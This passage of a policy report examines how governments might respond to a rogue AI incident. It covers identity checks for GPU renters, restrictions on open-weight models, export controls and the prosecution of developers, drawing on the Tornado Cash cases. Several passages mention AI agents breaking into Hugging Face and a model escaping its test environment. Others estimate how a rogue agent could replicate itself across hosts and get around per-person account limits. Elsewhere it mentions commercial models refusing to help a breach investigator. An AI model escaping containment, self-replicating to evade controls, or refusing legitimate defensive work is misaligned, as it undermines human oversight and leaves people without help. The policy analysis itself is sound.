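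Kagan also said that people reasonably regard emails, documents and photographs as their own even when Google stores them. But she repeated Carpenter's distinction between location data and bank records, so Miller's rule on bank records still stands.

Lawyers disagree about how long the third-party doctrine will last. NC Criminal Law's *Supreme Court Rules that a Geofence Warrant Is a Search* (2026) says Chatrie "casts serious doubt" on the doctrine for digital information. Justice Neil Gorsuch, who agreed only with the result, asked whether the majority meant to give it "a quiet burial". Before Chatrie, some state courts had ruled the other way. In 2025 Pennsylvania's highest court held that people generally have no reasonable expectation of privacy in unprotected Google searches, according to Fallon. That ruling now looks vulnerable.

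The main crypto case is *Harper*, brought by a Coinbase customer after the IRS obtained his records with a summons. In September 2024 the First Circuit, a federal appeals court, called the records "directly analogous to the bank records" in *Miller* (quoted in The Sentinel, 2026). *There Is Nothing Wrong with the IRS Serving John Doe Summonses* (Baker McKenzie, 2024) explains that the court also rejected his due-process claim, because the summons only gathered facts and did not decide anything about his rights. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2025 without giving a reason (ABA Banking Journal, 2025). That refusal sets no precedent, so other appeals courts could still disagree with the First Circuit.

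Applied to the records that rented compute and agent payments create, these cases suggest the following:

| Record | Closest precedent | Would the government need a warrant? |
|---|---|---|
| Name, address and card number given to a host | Miller | Probably not, but it would need a subpoena under the Stored Communications Act |
| Login times and internet addresses | The 1979 phone-number case | Probably not, though CDT thinks the act may require a court order |
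| Files and conversations on the rented machine | Chatrie | Probably |
| Payment records at a bank, card company or exchange | Miller and Harper | Probably not |
| Transfers on a public blockchain | None needed, since anyone can read them | No |
| A long list of everything an agent bought for someone | Carpenter and Chatrie | Unsettled |

The unsettled case could matter a lot if agent payments grow. An agent that makes 300 small payments a week for articles and data leaves a record more like a browsing history than a chequebook. A court might find that record as revealing as location data. But few people yet need a payment agent to live a normal life.

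*Electronic Cash, Decentralized Exchange, and the Constitution* (2019), by the crypto advocacy group Coin Center, argues that Miller does not cover people who pay each other directly from self-hosted wallets, because they have not given their information to any company. This is a serious objection to requiring wallet programmers to collect names. The argument does not help people who buy coins at an exchange, which already has their details.

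GPU hosts have rights too. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police inspect hotel guest registers on demand, because it gave hotels no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review the request. The Court did not question the duty to keep the registers. A law that let officials browse GPU hosts' customer lists would have the same problem.

### Checks that reveal less

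Supporters of identity checks reply that banks have used them for decades without ending privacy. The International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE) adds that cloud companies may not suffer the harm that anonymous accounts do to other people, so they have too little reason to check. Telephones are a weaker precedent, because Americans can still buy a prepaid phone anonymously.

A government could limit the checks to large customers, but this would miss a small agent. It could also focus on risky behaviour. The Institute for Security and Technology's *IST Submits Comments on the Bureau of Industry and Security's Proposed Regulation* describes a study of abuse-deterrence programmes that could earn cloud companies an exemption from the 2024 proposal's identity checks. A company running such a programme might notice an account that rents one server after another and copies the same files to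 each. EFF would probably object less to this than to collecting passports, though companies would monitor customers' activity more.

Another possibility is to prove a single fact without giving a name:

1. A government office checks a person's documents once and puts a digitally signed credential on their phone.
2. A GPU host asks for proof that the customer is a real person with fewer than three accounts there.
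3. The phone produces a mathematical proof of that fact, called a zero-knowledge proof. The host can verify it without learning anything else about the person.
4. The host keeps the proof, so a later breach exposes no passport or address.

*Personhood Credentials* (Adler, Hitzig and colleagues, 2024) proposes a system for distinguishing people from AI online. Each person gets one credential from an issuer, and websites cannot link that person's activity across services.

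A credential that limits how many accounts each person can open might work better against rogue agents than an ordinary identity check, because it would slow an agent's copying without requiring anyone to give their name. If the limit were three accounts per person, an agent would need ten willing people or ten stolen credentials to run 30 copies at one host. But it could use each credential to open three more accounts at every other host. To stop that, hosts would have to recognise when a credential had been used elsewhere, which would give up some of the privacy.

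Investigators would like it less because they would have no name to trace after an attack. It also wouldn't help people who have no documents to show the issuer.

### When have these objections won?

| Proposal | Industry that also objected | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Know-your-customer rule for banks, 1998 | Banks | Withdrawn |
| Identity checks at banks, 2001 | Banks, but weakly after the attacks | Adopted |
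| FinCEN's wallet proposal, 2020 | Crypto exchanges and investors | Withdrawn in 2026 |
| Commerce's cloud proposal, 2024 | Cloud and hosting companies | Not adopted |
| Texas age checks for pornography sites, 2023 | Pornography companies | Upheld in 2025 |

Every proposal that failed had an organised industry against it. CCIA (2024), a trade association of technology companies, raised privacy, security and competitiveness concerns about the cloud rule and said that Commerce risked exceeding its authority. In a joint letter with other associations, CCIA said the identity checks would do little for national security. The i2Coalition, most of whose members are small or medium-sized firms, also opposed the rule. The privacy arguments may have helped block these proposals, but the companies had their own reasons to oppose them.

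Civil-liberties objections can fail even when an industry supports them. In June 2025, the Supreme Court ruled 6–3 for Texas in *Free Speech Coalition v. Paxton*, a case about age checks on pornography sites. In August 2026, EFF told senators that federal courts had largely blocked state laws on the design of online services for young people, and it included Texas among its examples. For Texas, EFF's letter cites a 2023 brief from the same case but doesn't mention the ruling. This omission makes the constitutional case against online age checks look stronger than it is.

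Civil-liberties groups have more success without an industry's support when they challenge police access to records. An ACLU lawyer argued Carpenter's case, and the ACLU and EFF both supported Chatrie (EFF, *Victory! Supreme Court Says Constitution Protects People's Location Data*, 2026). State governments can also be allies. Many resisted the REAL ID Act of 2005, which set federal standards for driver's licences, and airport enforcement was delayed from 2008 to 2025. In Harper, West Virginia's attorney general led a group of states that asked the Supreme Court to recognise a right to privacy in financial records (West Virginia Attorney General, 2025), so some conservative states might oppose checks on payments.

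Opponents of identity checks can rely less on the public. In a 2023 Pew Research Center survey, 71% of American adults supported requiring age verification before people use social media. That question concerned children, and people might feel differently about checks on renting processors, which most have never done. But the survey gives little reason to expect mass opposition to identity checks in principle, and the objections raised to bank checks in 1998 had largely subsided by late 2001.

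CDT and EPIC's *FNPRM on Know Your Customer Requirements* (2026), a coalition letter against the FCC's phone plan, likewise supports reducing robocalls but opposes requiring identity documents from every subscriber. After a rogue AI incident, groups that take this position would have a good chance of narrowing an identity-check rule. They could ask lawmakers to exempt ordinary web hosting and to require that documents be deleted after each check and that officials get a subpoena before seeing a customer's name. They would probably need the cloud companies' help to stop the rule altogether.

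## Could the release of open-weight models be restricted?

Defenders of open-weight models already have the industry allies that privacy groups often lack. In 2023 and 2024, they fought over a California bill, a European law and a federal review. They did not get everything they wanted, but none of the three led to a ban on publishing weights.

### California's SB 1047

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. It covered models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage.

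Meta, Google, OpenAI, Andreessen Horowitz and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li all opposed or criticised California's AI safety bill, SB 1047. Two of the objections were specific to open weights. Developers can't shut down copies on other people's computers, and they might have been held responsible for what strangers did after retraining their models.

Wiener accepted part of this. His amendments limited the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled, and made anyone who spent at least $10 million retraining a model responsible for the result. A company that spent $12 million turning a Meta model into a hacking tool would have been responsible for it, but Meta would still have been responsible if the retraining had cost $50,000. Dangerous retraining is usually cheap, which would explain why Meta stayed opposed.

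Governor Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He objected that it singled out large, expensive models regardless of how people used them, and that smaller models could be just as dangerous. These objections have little to do with open weights and, if anything, support a wider bill. Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's SB 53, which requires large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents but gives the state no power to block a release.

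### The exemption in the EU AI Act

While the EU was negotiating its AI Act in 2023, Hugging Face, GitHub and Creative Commons jointly asked for lighter rules for open-source developers. The French company Mistral, which publishes many of its models, lobbied against strict rules for general-purpose models, and the French, German and Italian governments took a similar position.

They won a partial exemption. A developer that publishes a general-purpose model's weights under a free and open licence need not prepare the technical documentation that other developers must give regulators and business customers. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data.

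The EU AI Act's exemption for open-source models does not apply to models with "systemic risk", which the act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of these models must assess and reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was trained with about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly four times the threshold.

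A smaller model can stay below it. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so a model with 30 billion parameters trained on 36 trillion tokens would need

6 × (3 × 10¹⁰) × (3.6 × 10¹³) ≈ 6.5 × 10²⁴ operations.

A rogue agent could run such a model on one rented GPU, and its developer would probably qualify for the exemption.

These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers was due to begin in August 2026. Mistral signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for meeting the duties, but Meta refused to sign.

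### The NTIA review

In his 2023 AI order, President Biden asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, whether the government should restrict open weights. More than 300 companies, groups and individuals sent comments. Meta, Mozilla and smaller groups defended open weights. For example, the Abundance Institute's *Public Interest Comment* (2024) argued that open models increase competition and that the First Amendment limits the government's power to restrict them.

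The NTIA reported in July 2024 that the evidence did not justify restrictions, but it did not rule them out for future models. It proposed that the government collect evidence on what open models can do, compare it with agreed warning signs, and restrict releases if the risks grew.

The review gave defenders of open-weight models the result they wanted, but it was based only on evidence from 2024. President Trump then revoked the order that had prompted it and encouraged open-weight releases. Some of the monitoring happened anyway. The National Institute of Standards and Technology tests prominent open models after release, and in 2026 it identified one from Zhipu as the most capable yet at cyberattacks, according to the House Homeland Security Committee (2026). But the government has apparently never published a level of capability at which it would act.

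### The industry letter of July 2026

On July 24, 2026, Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta joined more than 20 technology companies in urging Washington not to impose broad restrictions on open models, three days after OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face (Miller, 2026, *Nvidia, Microsoft urge US to avoid broad restrictions on open AI models*). *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) later put the number of other signatories at over 230, so many presumably joined afterwards.

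The companies were mainly worried that officials would restrict Chinese open models, as some had suggested. The officials' reason was that Chinese developers had allegedly trained these models on the outputs of American ones, a practice called distillation. The Chinese company Moonshot AI had announced Kimi K3 on July 16 and was about to publish its weights.

The way Hugging Face reportedly investigated the break-in still helped the companies' case. According to *From Incident to Legislation in 48 Hours* (Park, 2026), commercial models refused to analyse the attack because their safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face's staff then ran Zhipu's open-weight GLM-5.2 on their own machines to examine more than 17,000 logs. The article seems to be machine-written, and it dates the agents' escape about three days later than OpenAI does, so the number may be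 unreliable. But Udinmwen also reported that GLM-5.2 helped contain the breach, so the main claim is probably right.

The incident gave defenders of open weights a strong example. Closed American models carried out the attack, other closed models refused to help the victim, and a Chinese model that anyone can download provided the help instead. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) argued around this time for keeping a mix of open and closed models so that defensive tools could spread widely.

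The Hugging Face example is weaker evidence than it seems, because a closed developer could solve the problem by giving vetted security teams a less restricted model. The lack of safeguards that helped Hugging Face would also help an attacker.

### The August framework and the September bill

The White House showed companies its voluntary testing framework on August 4. Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) reported in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* that, according to three people familiar with the framework, it would not apply to open models. The exemption apparently covers Chinese models as well as American ones. The White House had still not published the framework in mid-October, and Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions* that nobody outside knew which models it covers.

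*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by Nvidia and the new Little Tech Association. Open models may also have been exempted because the framework was about the most capable models, and open ones were still somewhat behind. If that was the main reason, the exemption might not last, because open models are catching up.

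In early September a bill advanced in Congress that would promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones (The Star, 2026, *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race*). The bill suited most of the letter's signatories. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models, and Meta was planning to publish the weights of its Muse Spark 1.2. Their lobbying has continued, and in December the Business Software Alliance asked lawmakers to preserve access to open models (Dille, 2026, *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*).

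### The case for restriction

People who want restrictions start from the fact that a release is permanent (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, *Beyond the Binary*, 2025). For example, Meta shared its first Llama model only with researchers in 2023, but a copy appeared on a file-sharing network about a week later.

This matters more as the models improve. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest model could build complete cyber exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The developer competes with Zhipu, but the government's own ranking is consistent with its report. The House Homeland Security Committee says a few thousand dollars of computing is enough to remove the safeguards from Zhipu's model.

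Open models can also misbehave without a malicious user. MacCarthy cites cybersecurity researchers who found that Kimi K3 had escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's system. He sees no reason to require Meta to test a closed version of Muse Spark but not an open one.

Some critics of open-weight models also have commercial reasons to oppose them. According to Truth on the Market, Dean Ball of OpenAI called these models "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. That argument concerns OpenAI's business as much as safety, and defenders of open weights will point this out whenever a developer of closed models asks for restrictions.

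Schiffer (2026) argues in *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* that curbing American open models would push the rest of the world towards Chinese ones. This is the main strategic argument against restrictions, and it is hard to answer as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their models. But Sharma reports that Beijing is considering export controls on the weights of its companies' best models, and such controls would weaken the argument a lot.

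### Is a weights file speech?

American courts might treat a ban on publishing weights as censorship. The main precedents come from the 1990s, when the government required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it online as an export.

Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, but the government required a license. In *Bernstein v. United States*, a Ninth Circuit panel ruled 2–1 in 1999 that source code was speech, because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. The panel therefore held that the licensing rules were a prior restraint, a requirement to get official permission before speaking, and that they gave officials too much discretion with too little court review. But the full court agreed to rehear the case and withdrew the opinion. The government relaxed its rules in 2000, and the court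 never issued a new decision.

In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. The Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code, but that the government may regulate what code does if it has a strong enough reason, such as national security. For much the same reason, another appeals court in 2001 upheld an order against a website that distributed a program for unlocking DVDs. *Junger* is still good law in the Sixth Circuit, which covers Ohio, Michigan, Kentucky and Tennessee.

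The government could probably restrict some model weights even if they are speech, and they may not be. People can read source code, but a weights file is billions of numbers that nobody can usefully read. Rozenshtein (2024) argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* that weights are mainly instructions for machines. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights. An article published by Lawfare argues instead that language models have a claim to the strongest First Amendment protection because they are made from expression and model expression.

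Rozenshtein has the better argument about model weights as a file of numbers, but a judge might still worry about a law that stops researchers from sharing their results. Vagle (2026) suggests in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* that any licensing scheme should include First Amendment protections, whichever view is right. In the Supreme Court's film censorship cases, those protections were a short deadline for officials and quick review by a judge. The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure has something like both.

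### Where could export controls still work?

Export rules have a gap for open weights. The Commerce Department's regulations generally do not cover published software and technology, because anyone can already get them.

In January 2025 the department created its first control on model weights, as part of the AI Diffusion Rule. According to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, but did not control open-weight models. A company would therefore have needed a licence to email its weights to a partner in Brazil, but could have published them online without one. *The Open-Weight Paradox* criticises this as a contradiction, but the department reasoned that the benefits of open publication outweighed the risks at the time, much as the NTIA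 had found.

Even the control on closed weights achieved little. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the whole Diffusion Rule, which contained the control. Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic’s Mythos But Major Questions Remain* noted that the department was not enforcing it.

Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still reduce these risks, but only at the right chokepoints, because developers lose control of a model once its weights are public. He begins with the order of June 12, 2026, which required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to Claude Mythos 5 or Fable 5, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone.

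The order worked because Anthropic still held the weights. By the same logic, Commerce could act against an open model at three points:

1. Before publication, it could tell an American developer that posting the weights would count as an export to every country. The developer would have to comply or sue.

2. After publication, it could go after companies that run the model for foreign customers, if it had authority over remote access. The Remote Access Security Act might provide that.

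3. It could restrict the advanced chips that foreign developers need to train the next model.

None of these measures would remove copies that people have already downloaded. Requiring a licence to publish would in practice be a ban, because a developer cannot know who will download a public file. An article in Just Security similarly objected that export controls would make developers of open models check their customers' identities and would destroy open access while doing little about domestic misuse.

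The encryption dispute is a precedent for a milder option. After 2000, people could publish encryption source code without a licence if they notified the government. A similar rule could require 30 days' notice before anyone publishes the weights of a very capable model. This would be far easier to defend in court, and the government could use the time for testing.

### Four measures

| Measure | What it would require | Position in early December 2026 |
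|---|---|---|
| Ban on release | Developers may not publish weights above some level of capability | No federal bill has a general ban; the July FRONTIER Act would allow temporary orders |
| Testing before release | Developers must assess a model before they publish it | Law in the EU for the largest models; exempt from the White House framework |
| Limits on hosting | Websites must remove a model, or cloud companies must refuse to run it | An executive order on Chinese models was reportedly under consideration in the summer |
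| Limits on Chinese models | Some or all Americans may not use them | In force for Pentagon systems and some other government uses |

How much an incident would change the odds of restrictions depends partly on whether investigators could trace it to an open model. They might do so quite easily if a hosting company seized the machine the agent was renting, because the weights would be on it. An agent running on a hijacked TV box might leave much less evidence.

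### A ban on release

A general ban is the least likely of the four. It would unite Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, universities and thousands of startups against it and face an immediate lawsuit. It would also come too late for the model that caused the incident. If an agent built on a model released in March did serious damage in September, Congress could forbid the next version, but copies of the March model held by the agent and everyone else would keep working.

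An emergency order against one unreleased American model is more plausible. The administration showed in June that it was willing to stop a launch, and a developer that had just caused a disaster would have few political allies. But most of the leading open models are Chinese, and their developers don't need US permission to release them.

### Testing before release

A requirement to test open-weight models would be much easier to pass, because the US government already wants tests for closed models and would only need to end the exemption for open ones. After a serious incident involving an open model, officials would struggle to explain why they had exempted such models.

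The usual objection to testing an open model is that it is pointless, since an attacker will remove the safeguards. One answer is to test the model with its safeguards already removed. OpenAI did roughly this in 2025 before it published its gpt-oss models, retraining them to see how dangerous they could become. MacCarthy's answer, that people can strip safeguards from closed models too, is weaker because a closed developer can cut off an account that misuses its model.

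In *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*, MacCarthy (2026) argues for mandatory testing as an alternative to banning Chinese models, a compromise that might appeal to both sides after an incident. He thinks the tests would be ineffective unless models that fail are banned, so he would make passing them a condition of access to the American market for every developer. That gives Washington some leverage over Moonshot, which earns money from paid access to Kimi K3, but much less over a developer that posts its model online and charges nothing.

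### Limits on hosting

MacCarthy would enforce a ban through the companies that host models. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or use a model run by a large cloud company, and American law can be enforced against both. He compares the objection that criminals would find copies anyway to the claim that gun laws disarm only the law-abiding. Critics reply that copies spread within minutes of a release.

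Both are partly right, depending on the size of the model. By Park's figures, Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and its files take up about 1.56 terabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so just loading the model takes 20 of them. At $2 an hour each, that comes to about $6,700 a week, compared with $170–340 for an agent on a single GPU. An agent running Kimi K3 would need a substantial host, which might notice it, while an agent running a small model could keep the weights on an ordinary disk and rent from almost anyone.

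Hosting limits could also come quickly. Sharma reported in September that the administration was considering an executive order to make American companies liable for hosting Chinese models. An order to take down one named model after an incident would burden only a few firms, and most of them would probably comply before a court ruled. A permanent duty to check every upload would be harder to carry out, because Hugging Face hosts more than two million models, many of them modified copies of other models, and a renamed copy is easy to miss. Foreign websites would also keep the files available.

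### Limits on Chinese models

Restrictions on Chinese models have the most support, but so far they have hardly affected private users. By June an interagency panel had approved adding DeepSeek and more than 100 other Chinese firms to the Entity List, which restricts exports to them, but the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing, according to *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026). In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent still said sanctions were "on the table". By mid-October the government had not listed anyone over distillation, according to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026).

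Adding a company to the Entity List would not stop Americans from downloading its models. Zhipu has been on the list since January 2025, and Hugging Face still used its GLM-5.2 model. Financial sanctions would go further, but the International Emergency Economic Powers Act does not let the president block the import of "information or informational materials". Judges relied on that exception in 2020 when they stopped Trump's first attempt to ban TikTok, and a company that wanted to keep using a Chinese model would surely cite it.

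Congress has therefore worked through government purchasing. A December 2025 defence law ordered DeepSeek's models off Pentagon systems within 30 days. Sharma notes that every limit Congress has enacted concerns what the government buys or uses, and doubts that a ban on downloads would be lawful.

A recent case gives some idea of what an incident would change. In late September and October 2026, an attacker used AI agents to break into 16 South Korean financial firms, including banks (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). According to Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, the security company CrowdStrike found that the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool with two Chinese open models, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and GLM-5.3. The attacker had also used Grok 4.6, an American model, and Claude Code, Anthropic's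 coding tool.

South Korean President Lee Jae Myung said AI had made it easy for people without specialised skills to hack (Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*). But the reforms that regulators announced in the following two weeks dealt with the banks. The regulators planned to hold chief executives and boards more accountable for security, and considered loosening a rule that keeps banks' internal networks separate from the internet, so that banks could use AI to defend themselves.

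In a joint report on November 20, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House committee on China cited the Korean attacks as an early warning. The report's 12 recommendations include keeping Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure, and building an American open-weight alternative (Smalley, 2026, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*). These measures would go beyond the current limits but would not ban anyone from downloading a model.

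In the Korean attacks, a human criminal did modest damage abroad. If a rogue agent built on a Chinese model shut down American hospitals, a purchasing ban would be almost certain and a ban for all critical infrastructure would be likely. The developer might also face sanctions within weeks, unless the president was trying to protect a trade deal with Beijing. A ban on private downloads would still be doubtful because of the courts and the many American companies that use these models. If the model came from Meta instead, politicians would have little reason to restrict Chinese models, and a testing requirement would be a more natural response.

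## Could developers be prosecuted for what others do with their models?

If a rogue agent built on an American open-weight model did serious damage, the Justice Department could look for an existing criminal law under which to charge the developer, without waiting for a testing requirement. The nearest precedents are the prosecutions of people who built crypto privacy tools and kept them running while criminals used them.

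### Storm, Pertsev and the Samourai founders

Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev founded Tornado Cash, the cryptocurrency mixer that the Treasury sanctioned in 2022 and delisted in 2025. In August 2023, New York prosecutors charged Storm and Semenov with conspiring to launder money, violate sanctions and run an unlicensed money transmitting business. The laundering and sanctions charges carry up to 20 years in prison each and the licensing charge up to five, according to the IRS's *Tornado Cash founders charged with money laundering and sanctions violations* (2023). Semenov was still at large two years after being charged.

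On August 6, 2025, after a four-week trial, a jury convicted Storm on the licensing charge but could not agree on the money laundering and sanctions charges. According to Mayer Brown's *The Tornado Cash Trial's Mixed Verdict* (2025), both sides accepted that Storm had not laundered money himself, that he had learned criminals were using Tornado Cash, and that other people used it legitimately. They disagreed about whether he had willingly taken part in the crimes.

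Prosecutors pointed to the Tornado Cash founder's profits, his upkeep of the service and his knowledge that criminals used it. He and his co-founders made more than $12 million, paid for the infrastructure, and kept the service running after the FBI publicly blamed North Korea's Lazarus Group for the Axie Infinity theft (the U.S. Department of Justice's *Founder Of Tornado Cash Crypto Mixing Service Convicted*). Victims of hacks had also written to them for help. According to the indictment, the founders announced a change to comply with sanctions but agreed in private chats that it would not work. The defence compared Tornado Cash to an encrypted messaging app or a hammer, and said the developers had tried to block some users.

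Storm then asked the judge, Katherine Polk Failla, to acquit him on all counts. She heard the motion on April 9, 2026, and proposed October 26, November 30 or January 2027 for a possible retrial on the two undecided charges. DL News expected her decision within several weeks (*Roman Storm defends Tornado Cash operation as judge weighs acquittal*). The first two dates have passed, and no retrial is known to have begun.

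Dutch police arrested Pertsev in August 2022, two days after the US sanctions. A Dutch court convicted him of money laundering in May 2024 and sentenced him to 64 months in prison. He appealed within days and later got permission to leave prison while he prepared the appeal, according to Cointelegraph's *Tornado Cash dev gets Dutch court nod to leave prison amid appeal*. At a preparatory hearing, his lawyers asked for details of the Chainalysis software behind some of the evidence, L33tz reported in *Pertsev Appeal*. The appeal was still pending in April 2026.

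Keonne Rodriguez and William Hill ran Samourai Wallet, a bitcoin wallet with a mixing service. In July 2025 they pleaded guilty to conspiring to run a business that transmitted the proceeds of crime, and in November a judge sentenced Rodriguez to five years in prison and Hill to four. In December President Trump said he would look at pardoning Rodriguez, but he is not known to have done so.

### What prosecutors have to prove

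| Charge | Knowledge or intent | Control over the money |
|---|---|---|
| Running an unlicensed money transmitting business | For the version used against Storm, knowing that the funds came from crime or were meant to support it | The business must transfer funds; Failla held that it need not have custody of them |
| Conspiracy to launder money | Agreeing to move money known to come from crime, for example in order to hide its source | None required of each conspirator |
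| Conspiracy to violate sanctions | Agreeing to break the rules willfully, meaning with knowledge that this is unlawful | None, since providing a service to a sanctioned group can be enough |

The jury gave no reasons, but the table suggests one. Storm had plainly agreed with his co-founders to run Tornado Cash, and he knew that some of the money was stolen. To convict him of laundering, jurors also had to find that he had joined an agreement to launder it. His lawyers mainly argued that failing to prevent a crime is different from agreeing to help with it.

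A business can break the law behind Storm's licensing conviction by lacking a state licence, failing to register with FinCEN, or knowingly transmitting criminal money (Raymond and Akbari, 2025, *DOJ Crypto Enforcement Is Shifting To Target Willfulness*). Prosecutors dropped the registration charge before trial. Peter Van Valkenburgh of Coin Center asked how anyone could be "unlicensed" when no agency licenses the conduct. Prosecutors replied that on Storm's reading a business could move unlimited criminal money as long as it also failed to register. Prosecutors have the better reading of the statute, which uses "unlicensed" as a label for all three kinds of business, but Failla herself had remarked on "the craziness of what the charge looks like".

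It is less clear whether a service must hold users' coins to count as a money transmitter. Many developers took FinCEN's 2019 guidance to mean that software which never holds them does not count, and FinCEN staff later told prosecutors much the same about Samourai. In the Tornado Cash case, according to L33tz in *Roman Storm Should Not Be Acquitted, Government Says*, prosecutors responded that Tornado Cash itself carried out the withdrawals. Users could withdraw through relayers, which submitted the transaction to the blockchain for a fee, and prosecutors counted the relayers as part of the business.

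### When does upkeep become a crime?

Judge Failla spent much of the April hearing trying to find out when Storm's conduct had become criminal. The prosecutor, Ben Arad, accepted that creating Tornado Cash was not a crime. He said Storm did not have to shut the service down, because he could have withdrawn from it, but that every step Storm took to further it was criminal. L33tz reports in *Acquittal For Storm?*, which is sympathetic to the defence, that Failla found this confusing.

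Arad also argued that improvements for honest users helped criminals, because clean money in the pools made dirty money harder to trace. Failla seemed unpersuaded, and answered that Microsoft improves Windows for good and bad users alike.

Arad's argument is stronger than that reply suggests, because a mixer's honest customers do hide the dishonest ones. But it would make nearly any improvement to a mixer a crime once the developers knew about one thief. It also does not apply to AI models, because a student who uses a model for homework does nothing to help a hacker who uses the same model.

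Storm's lawyer, Brian Klein, said that at most 15% of the money was illicit and that nobody could say when his client should have walked away. He called the prosecution "really a negligence case". Failla rejected that description because the government was relying on things Storm had done, but she said she might still find those acts insufficient.

### The Justice Department's change of policy

On April 7, 2025, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told prosecutors to stop "regulation by prosecution" of digital assets. They could charge licensing violations only if the defendant knew about the requirement and willfully broke it. He also told them to stop targeting exchanges and mixers for what their users did, except in cases that fit priorities such as hacking and terrorism. The exception is large, and Cohen, Wible and colleagues concluded in *DOJ Announces Policy Ending “Regulation by Prosecution”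 of Digital Assets* that platforms still faced a risk of prosecution.

The memo had mixed effects. New Jersey prosecutors agreed to dismiss one failure-to-register case. In New York, prosecutors dropped the registration charges against Storm and the Samourai founders but kept the charges about criminal money. Raymond and Akbari, whose firm filed a brief supporting Storm, thought the policy might change prosecutors' legal theories more than the kinds of cases they bring.

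Two weeks after the Storm verdict, Matthew Galeotti, the acting head of the department's Criminal Division, went further in a speech to the crypto industry. "Merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime," he said (*Acting Assistant Attorney General Matthew R. Galeotti Delivers Remarks*). He promised no new charges of transmitting criminal money against developers of truly decentralised software who lacked custody and control of users' assets. This did not help Storm, who had already been charged, and developers could still face other charges if they had criminal intent.

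By April 2026 Blanche was acting attorney general. According to Bitcoinist, he told a bitcoin conference that liability depended on conduct, knowledge and intent, and Storm's lawyers called their client's case the clearest test of whether the policy had really changed.

A model developer's lawyers would quote Galeotti, who also said that developers of neutral tools should generally not be held responsible for other people's misuse of them. But a later attorney general could abandon the policy without asking Congress, and the current one might make an exception after a disaster.

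### Bills to protect developers

Crypto groups want the protection in a statute. The Blockchain Regulatory Certainty Act, which Minnesota Republican Tom Emmer has sponsored for years, would specify that developers who cannot control customers' funds are not money transmitters. The House passed a version 294–134 in July 2025 as part of the CLARITY Act, a larger crypto bill. In January 2026, Chuck Grassley and Dick Durbin, the senior Republican and Democrat on the Senate Judiciary Committee, objected to including it in the Senate's crypto bill because it would weaken the law used against Storm. The Senate had not yet passed its crypto bill. A separate House bill, from Republicans Scott Fitzgerald and Ben Cline and Democrat Zoe Lofgren, would limit that criminal law to people who control customers' money.

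Neither bill would do much to protect someone who publishes a model, because both are about money transmission. An AI company could ask for a similar exemption for developers who do not control the computers their models run on. The company would need to get the exemption before a serious incident, since hardly any legislator would sponsor it afterwards.

### From a mixer to a weights file

The charge that convicted Storm would not fit a model developer, because publishing weights does not transfer anybody's money. Prosecutors would more likely try aiding and abetting a computer crime, or conspiracy to commit one. Both require an intention to help the crime. They would also look for the facts that made Storm's case persuasive:

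| Fact in Storm's case | Laboratory that publishes weights and leaves | Host that sells access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Continuing income | None | Fees from every user, including rogue agents |
| A service to maintain | None | The processors and the accounts |
| Warnings of criminal use | Perhaps, but too late to act on | Possible while it can still act |
| A way to withdraw help | None | It can close accounts |

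A developer that publishes weights and also sells access, as Moonshot does, falls in both columns, depending on which copy the agent uses.

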